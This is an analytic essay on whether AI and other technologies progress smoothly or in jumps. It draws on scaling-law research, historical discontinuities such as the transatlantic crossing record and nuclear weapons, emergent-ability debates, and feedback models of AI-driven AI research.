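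Suppose an old method scores 5 on some scale and improves by 0.1 a year, while a new method starts at 3 and improves by 0.5 a year. The new method catches up after five years, when both score 5.5. A graph of the best available method follows the old one until then and the new one afterwards, so it becomes steeper at that point but doesn't jump. People tend to switch as soon as the new method is slightly better, so the switch itself makes little difference to performance. Anyone who wanted advance warning would have had to watch the new method during the five years when it was still worse.

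Developers bring innovations into use in stages. AI companies usually try a change on small models before they use it in an expensive training run. By November 2023, OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It released the first, o1, in September 2024.

Suppose each innovation worth 1 in the random-step model takes four years to reach its full effect, adding 0.25 a year. Innovations still arrive once a year on average, so about four are taking effect at any time. Average growth remains 1 a year, but its standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.48. This smooths the measured curve only if the measurements capture the intermediate stages. If a company tests a method privately for two years and then releases the finished model, only the company sees the gradual improvement.

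### When the gain grows with compute

The clearest counterexample to the idea that large innovations must produce jumps is an innovation whose value grows as developers use more compute. The Transformer is one example, since its advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as compute to the power 0.28. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1 times a year. Rounding the exponent to 0.3, the yearly growth in the gain is

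$$4.1^{0.3} \approx 1.53$$

So a single invention raises efficiency by about 53% a year for as long as compute keeps growing at that rate. If it starts out level with the old method, it is about 12.7 times as efficient after six years. All of the progress in method comes from one innovation, yet the curve is a steady exponential with no jump. Someone who looked only at the graph might think researchers had been finding a steady stream of small improvements.

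Gundlach and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain much of the historical record. Earlier work measured algorithmic progress as a function of time, but Gundlach and colleagues argue that steady growth in compute may have driven this progress more than a steady supply of discoveries did. On this view, algorithmic progress would slow if compute stopped growing, even if researchers worked as hard as before.

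The curve is smoother when an invention has only a small advantage at the time developers adopt it, because that initial advantage arrives at once and only the later growth is gradual. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels, which would have been a very large step if it had arrived all at once. But the modern design includes components that researchers added after 2017, and attention was already in use before then. The estimate is also an extrapolation, so it doesn't settle how much of the gain was sudden.

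Gundlach and colleagues describe algorithmic progress as more punctuated than smooth exponential trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. Capability can still follow a smooth curve, because the inventions can be far apart in time while the gains from each one accumulate every year. They also say some methods may be worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. Such a method would overtake its rival as compute grew, much as guns overtook crossbows, but a developer who tested it only on small models would probably discard it.

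### Sudden skills and smooth scaling

Neural network training is a well-studied case of sudden gains that add up to a smooth curve. The gains are skills that the network learns, not innovations in method, so the case is mainly a test of how such gains add up.

As developers make language models larger, the average error in predicting text falls along a smooth power law, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both. They assumed that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills, which they called quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first, and the frequency $p_k$ with which text calls for the $k$-th skill falls as a power law. The error that remains after $n$ skills is then proportional to the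 total frequency of the skills still missing:

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}, \qquad L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} p_k \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L_n$ is the average error after $n$ skills and $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of learning removes. If every skill uses the same number of a network's adjustable parameters, $n$ is proportional to the network's size, and the error falls smoothly as a power of size.

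Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three digits in a string of a hundred zeros and ones contained an odd or an even number of ones. It had to learn which three digits mattered. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. On each subtask, the error stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average error over all the subtasks fell smoothly.

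Michaud and colleagues found a less tidy pattern in real language when they tested Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about ten million pieces of text. The average error of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, though the largest model departed from it. Predictions of some individual words improved abruptly at one model size, but most improved at several sizes. This could mean that most words depend on many skills, or that learning is gradual at every level, and Michaud and colleagues concede that the second explanation may be simpler. Some of the abrupt improvements may also have been noise, because there was only one training run for each model size.

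They also tried to find the skills directly by grouping predictions that seemed to use the same parts of a small model. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

Later work has refined this picture. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 similar tasks and found that the drop in average error took 22.6 times as long as the drop on the median task. They also let skills depend on each other, so that the order of learning reflects both how often a skill is useful and how hard it is given what the network already knows. When a task needed two skills, its error could fall to a halfway level, stay there, and fall again when the network learned the second skill. All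 such results require a large number of tasks, a condition that *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) makes explicit.

It is less clear whether this mechanism explains the scaling of real language models. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how fast error falls with longer training. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studied artificial languages built from nested grammatical rules. In next-word prediction, the frequencies of the rules affected local details of the learning curve but not its overall exponent, whereas in the quantization model the frequencies determine the exponent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers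 can identify the supposed skills only afterwards, and that what they find often doesn't correspond to skills a person would recognise. Even so, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the quantization model to analyse how a network's design affects its scaling, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for training on limited text.

For innovation, the most important assumption is that the skills that reduce error most are learned first. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and an endless list of skills, the first skill removes about 32% of the removable error. The hundredth removes about 0.05% of it, or 0.4% of what is left by then. The curve is smooth after the first few skills because the largest steps come at the beginning. If networks learned the same skills in random order, the 32% drop could come at any time. Researchers may not find innovations in order of size. They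 may well find the easy gains first, but easy gains aren't always large, and a large gain can come late, as the Transformer did after decades of work on neural networks.

### When a few contributors dominate

Averaging works well when no contributor is too large a part of the total. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, studied what happens otherwise, using the example of firms in a national economy. If each firm's output fluctuates independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of total output is

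$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_N^2}$$

where $w_i$ is firm $i$'s share of the total. For $N$ equal firms the square root comes to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Gabaix took 12% a year as the typical fluctuation of a firm. A million equal firms would then produce fluctuations of only 0.012% in national output, when the real figure is around 1%. Economists had therefore looked for causes that affect the whole economy at once, such as wars and changes of policy.

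But firm sizes are far from equal. They follow a power law, in which the proportion of firms larger than $x$ falls as $x^{-\zeta}$. For American firms the exponent $\zeta$ is close to 1, which is known as Zipf's law. Under that law, the largest of $N$ firms has a size of about $N$, and the sizes of all $N$ firms add up to about $N \ln N$. The largest firm's share is therefore about $1/\ln N$, which shrinks very slowly as firms are added, and fluctuations in the total shrink just as slowly.

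| Distribution of sizes | How fluctuations shrink | A thousand contributors | A million contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, or with thin tails ($\zeta > 2$) | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Fat tails, $\zeta = 1.5$ | $1/N^{1/3}$ | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Zipf's law, $\zeta = 1$ | $1/\ln N$ | 0.145 | 0.072 |

These figures leave out a constant factor, which for fat tails depends on how large the biggest contributors happen to be. Without that factor, a million contributors under Zipf's law produce about as much fluctuation as 190 of equal size, and going from a thousand contributors to a million only halves the fluctuation.

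Gabaix found that movements specific to the hundred largest American firms seem to explain about a third of the variation in the country's growth. A single firm can matter even more in a smaller economy. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000. Building on Gabaix's result, di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) showed that shocks to large firms help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies.

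Gabaix calls an economy dominated by large firms "granular", because it consists of a few big grains. In the terms used here, it is lumpy.

The same arithmetic applies to fields of research. In the earlier example, 25 equal fields reduced the roughness from 1 to 0.2. If the second field counts half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the first makes up 26% of the index and the roughness is 0.33. If the sizes of AI innovations have tails like those of citations, a few hundred innovations are enough for a smooth curve, but if the tails are like those of firm sizes, one large innovation can still make the curve jump even when there are very many others. There is too little evidence on individual innovations to tell which they resemble.

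### Steps that arrive together, and fields with few workers

Averaging also relies on innovations in different fields being independent, which is doubtful for AI. A better general method for training networks can improve translation, programming and image recognition within the same year. If the yearly growth of any two fields has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of an average over $n$ fields is

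$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With 25 fields and a correlation of 0.2, the roughness is 0.48, more than twice its value for independent fields. Adding more fields barely reduces it, since even with infinitely many it would be 0.45. A broad index can therefore jump when one innovation is useful almost everywhere, and most people expect advanced AI to be that general.

Small innovations can bunch together too. Suppose a hundred improvements a year, each worth 0.01, reach the public in batches of ten at random times. The roughness rises from 0.1 to 0.32, the same as for ten innovations a year worth 0.1 each. Forecasters could allow for the batches if they came on a fixed schedule, but AI companies often release a model when it is ready or when a rival has released one.

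Finally, smoothing is weak in fields where few people work. New ideas are rare, and large gaps can remain because nobody is trying to build the intermediate versions. Powered flight attracted very little of the world's research effort around 1900. The Wright brothers had predecessors such as the glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, but in a few years they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control an aircraft. If they had had hundreds of well-funded rivals, other people would probably have made some of those advances first, and the record would show more intermediate machines. It would still show a break, because an aeroplane with nine tenths of the lift it needs can't take off.

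## How a curve can jump without a large innovation

The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but ships still held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for decades. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew non-stop from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified wartime bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* equates the jump to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. The aeroplane was a large innovation, but it was sixteen years old by then, and the improvements that made the crossing possible had been small.

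### Crossing a threshold

An aircraft has to fly about 1,600 miles without landing before it can compete for the Atlantic crossing record. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that this threshold explains the jump in speed. The Wright Flyer could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have beaten the liners' trend by only about six years, but early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. Engineers improved speed as well as range in the years before an aeroplane could make the crossing, so those gains in speed all showed up in the record at once.

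The slow progress of the liners made the jump look even larger. On a straight-line trend, a jump of 351 years implies that they had been gaining only about 0.22 knots a year. Their last record, about 26 knots, was ten years old when Alcock and Brown averaged 106:

$$J \approx \frac{106 - 26}{0.22} - 10 \approx 350 \text{ years}$$

The airspeed record, which has no range requirement, had no comparable jump in 1919. Its only jump of more than ten years between 1903 and 1976 was a 19-year jump in 1956.

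Long-range missiles repeated the pattern in 1957. Until then, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was to put it on a plane. The Soviet R-7 missile travelled at about 10,000 knots, a jump that AI Impacts estimates at around 500 years. Here the threshold also dictated the speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it can only go far by going fast. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at the most efficient angle covers the distance $R$ at a ground speed of

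$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots. Rockets could improve as gradually as anyone liked, but the first one to cross the ocean had to be many times faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone who was watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

The same thing could happen when AI replaces a person in a job that requires many skills. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't replace the driver until its weakest skill is good enough. By then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety might improve suddenly when such cars become common. One reply is that people can often use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers already do with computer navigation.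 But this doesn't work for every skill, since a driver who is still steering can't use a computer's reaction time.

There is also an economic reason to doubt that thresholds cause jumps in the things people care about most. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres a second is a hundred times as useful as one that fires at just under. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. If they do, the speed of the best gun jumps, but its value for money hardly changes, because buyers pay for the improvement. This argument assumes that manufacturers can foresee the threshold and cross it by spending more. AI Impacts presents it as theory and doesn't know how well history supports it.

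### Parts that work only together

Aeroplanes were useful for other things while their range was growing, but some devices do nothing until they are complete. The ten-part machine in the previous section still worked at 80% of full performance with one part missing. Suppose a different machine needs all ten parts to work at all. Its performance stays at zero while engineers invent the first nine, then jumps to 100% when they add the tenth, which may be a small innovation such as a better valve.

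It's hard to say how large an innovation the valve was. Removing it stops the machine, but so does removing any other part, so if we test by removing one part at a time, we credit each of the ten with the whole gain. If we share the credit equally, each part gets 10% and the top three get 30%. By that measure the progress was fairly granular, even though the curve rose all at once.

*Missing gear for intelligence*, another Issawiki entry, applies this idea to AI. It distinguishes the missing gear from a "secret sauce", a huge conceptual breakthrough that makes intelligence possible. Both ideas predict a discontinuity, but the missing gear can be a small final piece. For example, an AI might be useless for AI research at one level of ability and helpful at a slightly higher one, because it can now automate some part of the work. Neither idea establishes that AI has a missing gear.

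The usual historical example is the atomic bomb. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT, a jump equal to around seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives two reasons for the jump. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with about a thousandfold gap between the richest chemical fuel and the poorest nuclear one. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material to sustain a chain reaction, so engineers couldn't start with a weak nuclear bomb and improve it.

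A powerful new principle doesn't guarantee a jump in performance. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to beat piston cars were only slightly faster. The speed record then climbed more steeply. Nuclear bombs might have followed the same path if they had worked badly at first, as most new machines do.

A commenter on Grace's post objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. Low-grade plutonium can "fizzle", blowing the bomb apart before it releases much energy, and the later American Davy Crockett weapon had the force of only about ten tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that Grace was talking about power per unit of weight, a measure by which the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. The objection still weakens the claim that physics left no room for intermediate steps. The bomb is also an imperfect example of a missing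 gear, since fission was itself a large discovery, though the critical mass helps explain why its effects came so suddenly.

People in the takeoff debate also use nuclear physics for a different comparison. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, distinguishes the jump in weapon power from the behaviour of a single nuclear pile, which changes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as its builders add material. If each neutron leads to $k$ new ones on average, then after $n$ generations the number of neutrons is multiplied by $k^n$. After a thousand generations, a million neutrons would become about 43 at $k = 0.99$ and about 21 billion at $k = 1.01$.

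*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this case to argue that smooth progress in AI needn't have mild results. The physics does show that a tiny change in a cause can completely change the outcome. But above the threshold, neutrons produce more neutrons in a feedback loop, and feedback loops can also be slow. We can't infer how fast such a loop would run in AI from the bomb's place in the history of explosives.

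### Pass marks and "emergent abilities"

Sometimes the jump comes from the scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a simple case, in which a model's underlying score $z$ rises slowly with its scale $s$, but the test reports only whether the score is above a pass mark $\tau$:

$$z_s = a \log s + b, \qquad A_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_s > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

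A model just below the mark gets nothing, and a slightly larger one gets full marks.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models showed "emergent abilities". On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls these abilities some of the most interesting phenomena in the scaling of language models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from tests that gave no credit for partial success. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they replotted the results with continuous measures and found mostly smooth curves, though they allowed that some real jumps could exist.

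Suppose a task has a 20-word answer, and the test marks an answer correct only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{20}$. Suppose also that the error rate per word halves with each larger model.

| Model | Error rate per word | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% |
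| 2 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 10% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 36% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% |

The error rate falls by the same factor from each model to the next, while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A researcher who tested only the second and fourth models would see the score jump from about 1% to 36%. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) makes the same argument about any measure of the form $x^n$ when researchers have only a few points on the curve.

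Schaeffer's explanation covers only part of the evidence. Du and colleagues tested it in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) using two multiple-choice exams. They scored models by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and by the squared error of their probabilities. All three measures began to improve only once the model's training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level, so the turning point remained even with continuous scoring. But a curve that is flat and then starts to climb has changed slope, and has not necessarily jumped in the sense used here.

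*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models of the same kind trained from different random starting points. On tasks such as adding numbers longer than those in training, the runs fell into two groups, those that learned the skill and those that failed. To rule out an effect of the scoring, the study switched to a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any one piece of the answer, and the two groups remained. If larger models simply succeed more often, the average over many runs could rise smoothly even though each run either learns the skill or doesn't.

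*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found similar randomness in the Pythia models, including in when a skill appears during training. Intervening on a few small parts of a model's attention mechanism could also make a skill appear early. That looks a lot like a missing gear, since most of what the skill required must already have been in place. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which a pass mark can't explain.

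A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported cases but not all. It is still unclear which of the rest reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. Both sides of this dispute describe jumps that need no innovation. The training method stays the same, and the ability appears because the model is larger or has trained for longer.

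A jump in the test score can still matter when the underlying measure is smooth. A computer program with one wrong line may not run, so a programmer may care much more about whether the whole answer is right than about the error rate per word. The smooth measure is useful because people can use it to predict the jump. Someone who knew the error rates of the first three models in the table, and the length of the answer, could have worked out roughly how well the fifth would do.

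### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology to find out how common jumps are. The researchers began with around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. Some came from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora or responses to a bounty, and others from an image search for abrupt graphs. The researchers then looked for measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. They excluded contrived measures, such as how much seltzer one grocery shop delivered to a researcher's street each week.

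Across the trends, 63 events produced 88 jumps, each worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Many of the jumps were in sparse or irregular data, where a point far from the trend is less surprising. Only ten events produced a jump that was worth more than a century of progress and clearly broke an established pattern.

| Event | Measure | Approximate jump in years |
|---|---|---|
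| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
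| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapon delivery | 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one such jump. On average, these jumps supplied about 14% of the total progress in a trend, or 38% in the trends that had one, so most of the progress came in other ways. Because AI Impacts went looking for jumps, these rates are loose upper bounds for similar technologies.

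Several of the ten events depended as much on money and motive as on invention. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired about 25 miles into the air. The previous known record was around one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and its main purpose was to frighten people. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The *Great Eastern*, a giant British steamship, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic telegraph failed within about a month, and most of the eight-year wait for a second seems to have been due to a lack of support.

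Famous innovations, by contrast, often caused no jump as large as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet, the neural network that won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, though that trend was based on just two earlier years. Penicillin caused no jump that large in American syphilis deaths. It doesn't appear to have been much more effective than the previous drug for people who took it, but it was far less unpleasant to take. So the size of a jump is poor evidence of the size of the innovation behind it.

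Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one such change, and in fourteen of them a change coincided with a jump. After the new superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress. Part of the overlap may come from the method, since a steeper trend with few data points can register as a jump.

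The kind of measure seems to matter too. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features, such as ship size, that are desirable but aren't the whole point of the product. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that when people care a lot about a measure, they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The liners fit this, since shipping companies competed for the crossing record and progress was gradual. But the sample is small, and many of the product features are heights and sizes, which one rich or ambitious builder can increase alone.

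### Choosing a measure and a trend

The atomic bomb brought a jump in explosive power per weight, but no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that, in 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, excluding development. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Including development and factories, the first nine bombs averaged about $111,000 a ton. The evidence is weak because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and there isn't enough data on earlier prices to measure a jump.

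Which of these measures matters depends on what the buyer wants. An air force cares about weight, since one plane can deliver an atomic bomb while the equivalent in TNT would take a fleet. Grace therefore thinks that the full cost of an attack, including planes and crews, might have changed more abruptly than the cost of the explosives. Similarly, how much the first Atlantic telegraph improved on ships depended on the length of the message. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, which made it far faster than a ship for short messages but slower for anything over about 1,400 words.

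Even with the measure settled, the size of a jump depends on the trend we compare it with. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the largest British warships. If their size was growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years early by cargo capacity and 407 by weight. But the capacity of the warships, $T$, actually fits a hyperbola better:

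$$T = \left(\frac{c}{1869 - t}\right)^{1/3}$$

Here $t$ is the year and $c$ is a constant. On this curve, ships double in size each time the years left until 1869 shrink to an eighth of what they were, and they become infinitely large in 1869. Because the curve reaches every size before 1869, a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, however big it was. By that standard the *Great Eastern* was about as large a jump as possible, yet it was only 11 years ahead of the curve by capacity, or 13 by weight.

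The hyperbola fits the warships up to the 1860s very well, and it removes all eleven of the jumps in capacity that appear against an exponential trend. But it was a terrible forecast, because it reaches infinity in 1869, and nobody built a ship with more internal volume than the *Great Eastern* until 1901. A curve can fit past data closely and still be the wrong standard for judging what comes next.

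In *Discontinuous Progress*, Nuño Sempere measured the *Great Eastern* by length and got a different answer, a jump of about 40 years. Using length instead of volume can't by itself explain the difference from 400 years. If ships keep the same proportions and grow exponentially, volume grows three times as fast as length on a logarithmic scale, but the *Great Eastern*'s lead in volume is also three times as large, so both measures give the same number of years. The comparison with other kinds of ship, or a different fit to the trend, probably matters more.

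### Setting the forecast in advance

One objection to this freedom is that somebody can always find a smooth measure after the event. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* makes a version of this objection. The program AlphaGo shocked much of the world when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Researchers could afterwards plot how Go programs had been improving in the background, but that didn't make the win any less surprising, because nobody had consulted such a graph beforehand.

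The objection is right about searches made in hindsight. Suppose an event could affect twenty measures, and each has a one-in-five chance of staying on its trend, independently of the others. The chance that at least one stays smooth is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 99\%$$

Real measures tend to move together, which lowers this figure, but anyone with enough measures to choose from will probably find a smooth one. Someone who wants to show that progress jumped can search in the same way. Calling progress continuous or discontinuous therefore conveys almost no information if the speaker chooses the measure after seeing the results.

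The remedy is to choose the measure, the method of extrapolation and the size of miss that would count as a jump before the new data comes in. A forecaster in 1910 might have chosen the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing and extended the liners' trend of 0.22 knots a year. Anything above about 30 knots in 1919 would then have been a jump of more than ten years' progress, and the actual figure was 106 knots. That forecast would have been wrong however smoothly airspeed had risen. A second forecaster, using the same measure, might have predicted that aeroplanes would take the record as soon as they could fly 1,600 miles, at whatever speed they had then reached, and would have been right.

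The second forecaster needed to know both that aeroplanes were improving and how range and speed would affect the crossing record. The formula $p^{20}$ provides that kind of link for the 20-word test. Hardly anyone had such a link for the atomic bomb until about 1939, when physicists began to think that nuclear weapons were plausible. The smoother curve for the cost of explosives would have given no warning of the bomb.

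## How small innovations can add up to a fast takeoff

A technology can improve enormously in a short time without any jump or large innovation. Suppose one team of engineers makes its system 1% better every week. A second team gets nowhere for almost twenty years and then has a breakthrough that makes its system ten times better. The first team's gains compound to about 68% a year:

$$1.01^{52} \approx 1.68, \qquad 1.01^{1040} \approx 31{,}000$$

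After twenty years, the first team's system is about 31,000 times as good as it was at the start, while the second team's is ten times as good.

The second team's breakthrough is worth about 231 of the first team's weekly improvements, but the first team makes 1,040 of them in the same period. On a logarithmic scale, speed is the average step size multiplied by the number of steps a year, and the second team's steps are too rare. To keep pace, it would need a tenfold breakthrough every four and a half years. Anyone who judged speed by lumpiness would wrongly pick the second team, because all of its progress comes from one improvement, while the first team's top three supply only 0.3% of its progress.

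### When better AI speeds up research

The first team's pace stays constant because its system doesn't help with the engineering. AI can help with AI research, so its rate of progress may depend on how good it already is. The simplest equation for this feedback loop is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = rA^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI relative to where it started, $t$ is time in years, and $r$ is the growth rate at the start. The exponent $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly gain in $A$ increases when $A$ itself rises by 1%. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

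$$\text{growth rate} = rA^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

An AI that is 1% better has to gain 1% more each year to keep growing at the same percentage rate. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the feedback is too weak to sustain that rate, and percentage growth slows even though AI keeps improving. If $\varepsilon$ is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If it is above 1, each improvement makes the next 1% gain come sooner, so the percentage growth rate rises.

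With $r = 0.7$ a year, AI starts out doubling about once a year, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. The paths separate later.

| Elasticity $\varepsilon$ | First thousandfold gain | Second thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 years | 85 years |
| 1.0 | 9.9 years | 9.9 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |

The last row comes from solving the equation for the time needed to reach a given level:

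$$t = \frac{1 - A^{-0.2}}{0.2 \times 0.7}$$

This gives about 5.35 years for $A = 1{,}000$ and 6.69 years for $A = 1{,}000{,}000$. The millionfold gain could consist of about 1,390 improvements of 1% each. They would arrive about 70 times a year at first, 280 times a year after the first thousandfold gain, and 1,100 times a year, or three a day, by the end. At the starting rate, one improvement equals about five days of progress, so self-improvement doesn't by itself imply a jump.

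To see where the size of a step enters, let $s$ and $\lambda$ again be the size of a step and the number of steps a year, with $\lambda$ now depending on $A$. The growth rate is then

$$s\,\lambda(A) = rA^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

Growth accelerates if this product rises with $A$. If every step were half as large but steps came twice as often at each level, the curve would be the same, and the condition $\varepsilon > 1$ does not depend on step size.

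Large steps could even slow progress. If the millionfold gain comes entirely from six tenfold breakthroughs, and researchers can't use any part of one until it is finished, they spend longer working with their old tools. The gain then takes about 8.4 years instead of 6.7.

The condition tells us whether growth accelerates, not how fast it is. At $\varepsilon = 1.01$ growth accelerates, but the first thousandfold gain takes 9.5 years, hardly less than the 9.9 years at $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 1.2$ with a starting rate of 0.07 instead of 0.7, the same gain takes 53 years. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.8 but the starting rate is 7, the growth rate falls from the beginning, yet the gain takes only about two years. A forecast of speed therefore needs $\varepsilon$, the starting rate and the size of the gain.

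With $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $r = 0.7$, the equation predicts that $A$ becomes infinite after 7.1 years. No real technology can do that, so the elasticity has to fall at some point. How far AI advances before it falls is more important than the infinite value in the equation.

### From Davidson's model to a network of loops

Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model was an early attempt to forecast AI progress using this kind of feedback. In the model, developers train AI with growing amounts of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, including some of the work of designing chips and improving AI methods, which makes effective compute grow faster. AI takes over these tasks gradually, without a decisive breakthrough, yet the model's forecasts, given in the first section, still leaned towards a takeoff of a few years.

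Davidson and others have since studied parts of this loop separately. In 2025 he and Daniel Eth asked whether automated AI research could make software improve at an accelerating rate, and he and Tom Houlden asked how quick and big such an explosion would be. In April 2026 Davidson, Houlden and the economists Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek published a general theory of growth in networks of technologies that help each other improve.

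A network can accelerate when none of its parts could do so alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI methods speeds up further work on methods by 0.7%, and a 1% improvement in chips speeds up further work on chips by 0.7%. Each technology falls 0.3 short of sustaining its own growth rate. But if a 1% improvement in either also speeds up work on the other by 0.4%, the two together accelerate, because the product of the links between them exceeds the product of the shortfalls:

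$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16 \;>\; 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

If the links were only 0.2 each, their product would be 0.04 and growth would fade. Many separate improvements in how the two fields use each other's work could raise each link to 0.4.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI research and tries to estimate how strong the loops are now. In its basic model, $A$ stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the compute needed to train an AI of a given ability. In one loop, past discoveries can directly make later ones easier or harder. In the other, which the paper calls the core loop, better methods produce more capable AI, which then contributes to research.

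The elasticities multiply along a loop, and the totals for the loops add up:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{\text{methods to AI}} \times \varepsilon_{\text{AI to research}}$$

For example, suppose the direct loop contributes 0.4, a 1% gain in the efficiency of methods makes AI 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up the discovery of methods by 0.2%. The core loop then contributes $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, which brings the total to 0.8. AI is speeding up its own improvement, but not by enough to keep the growth rate from falling.

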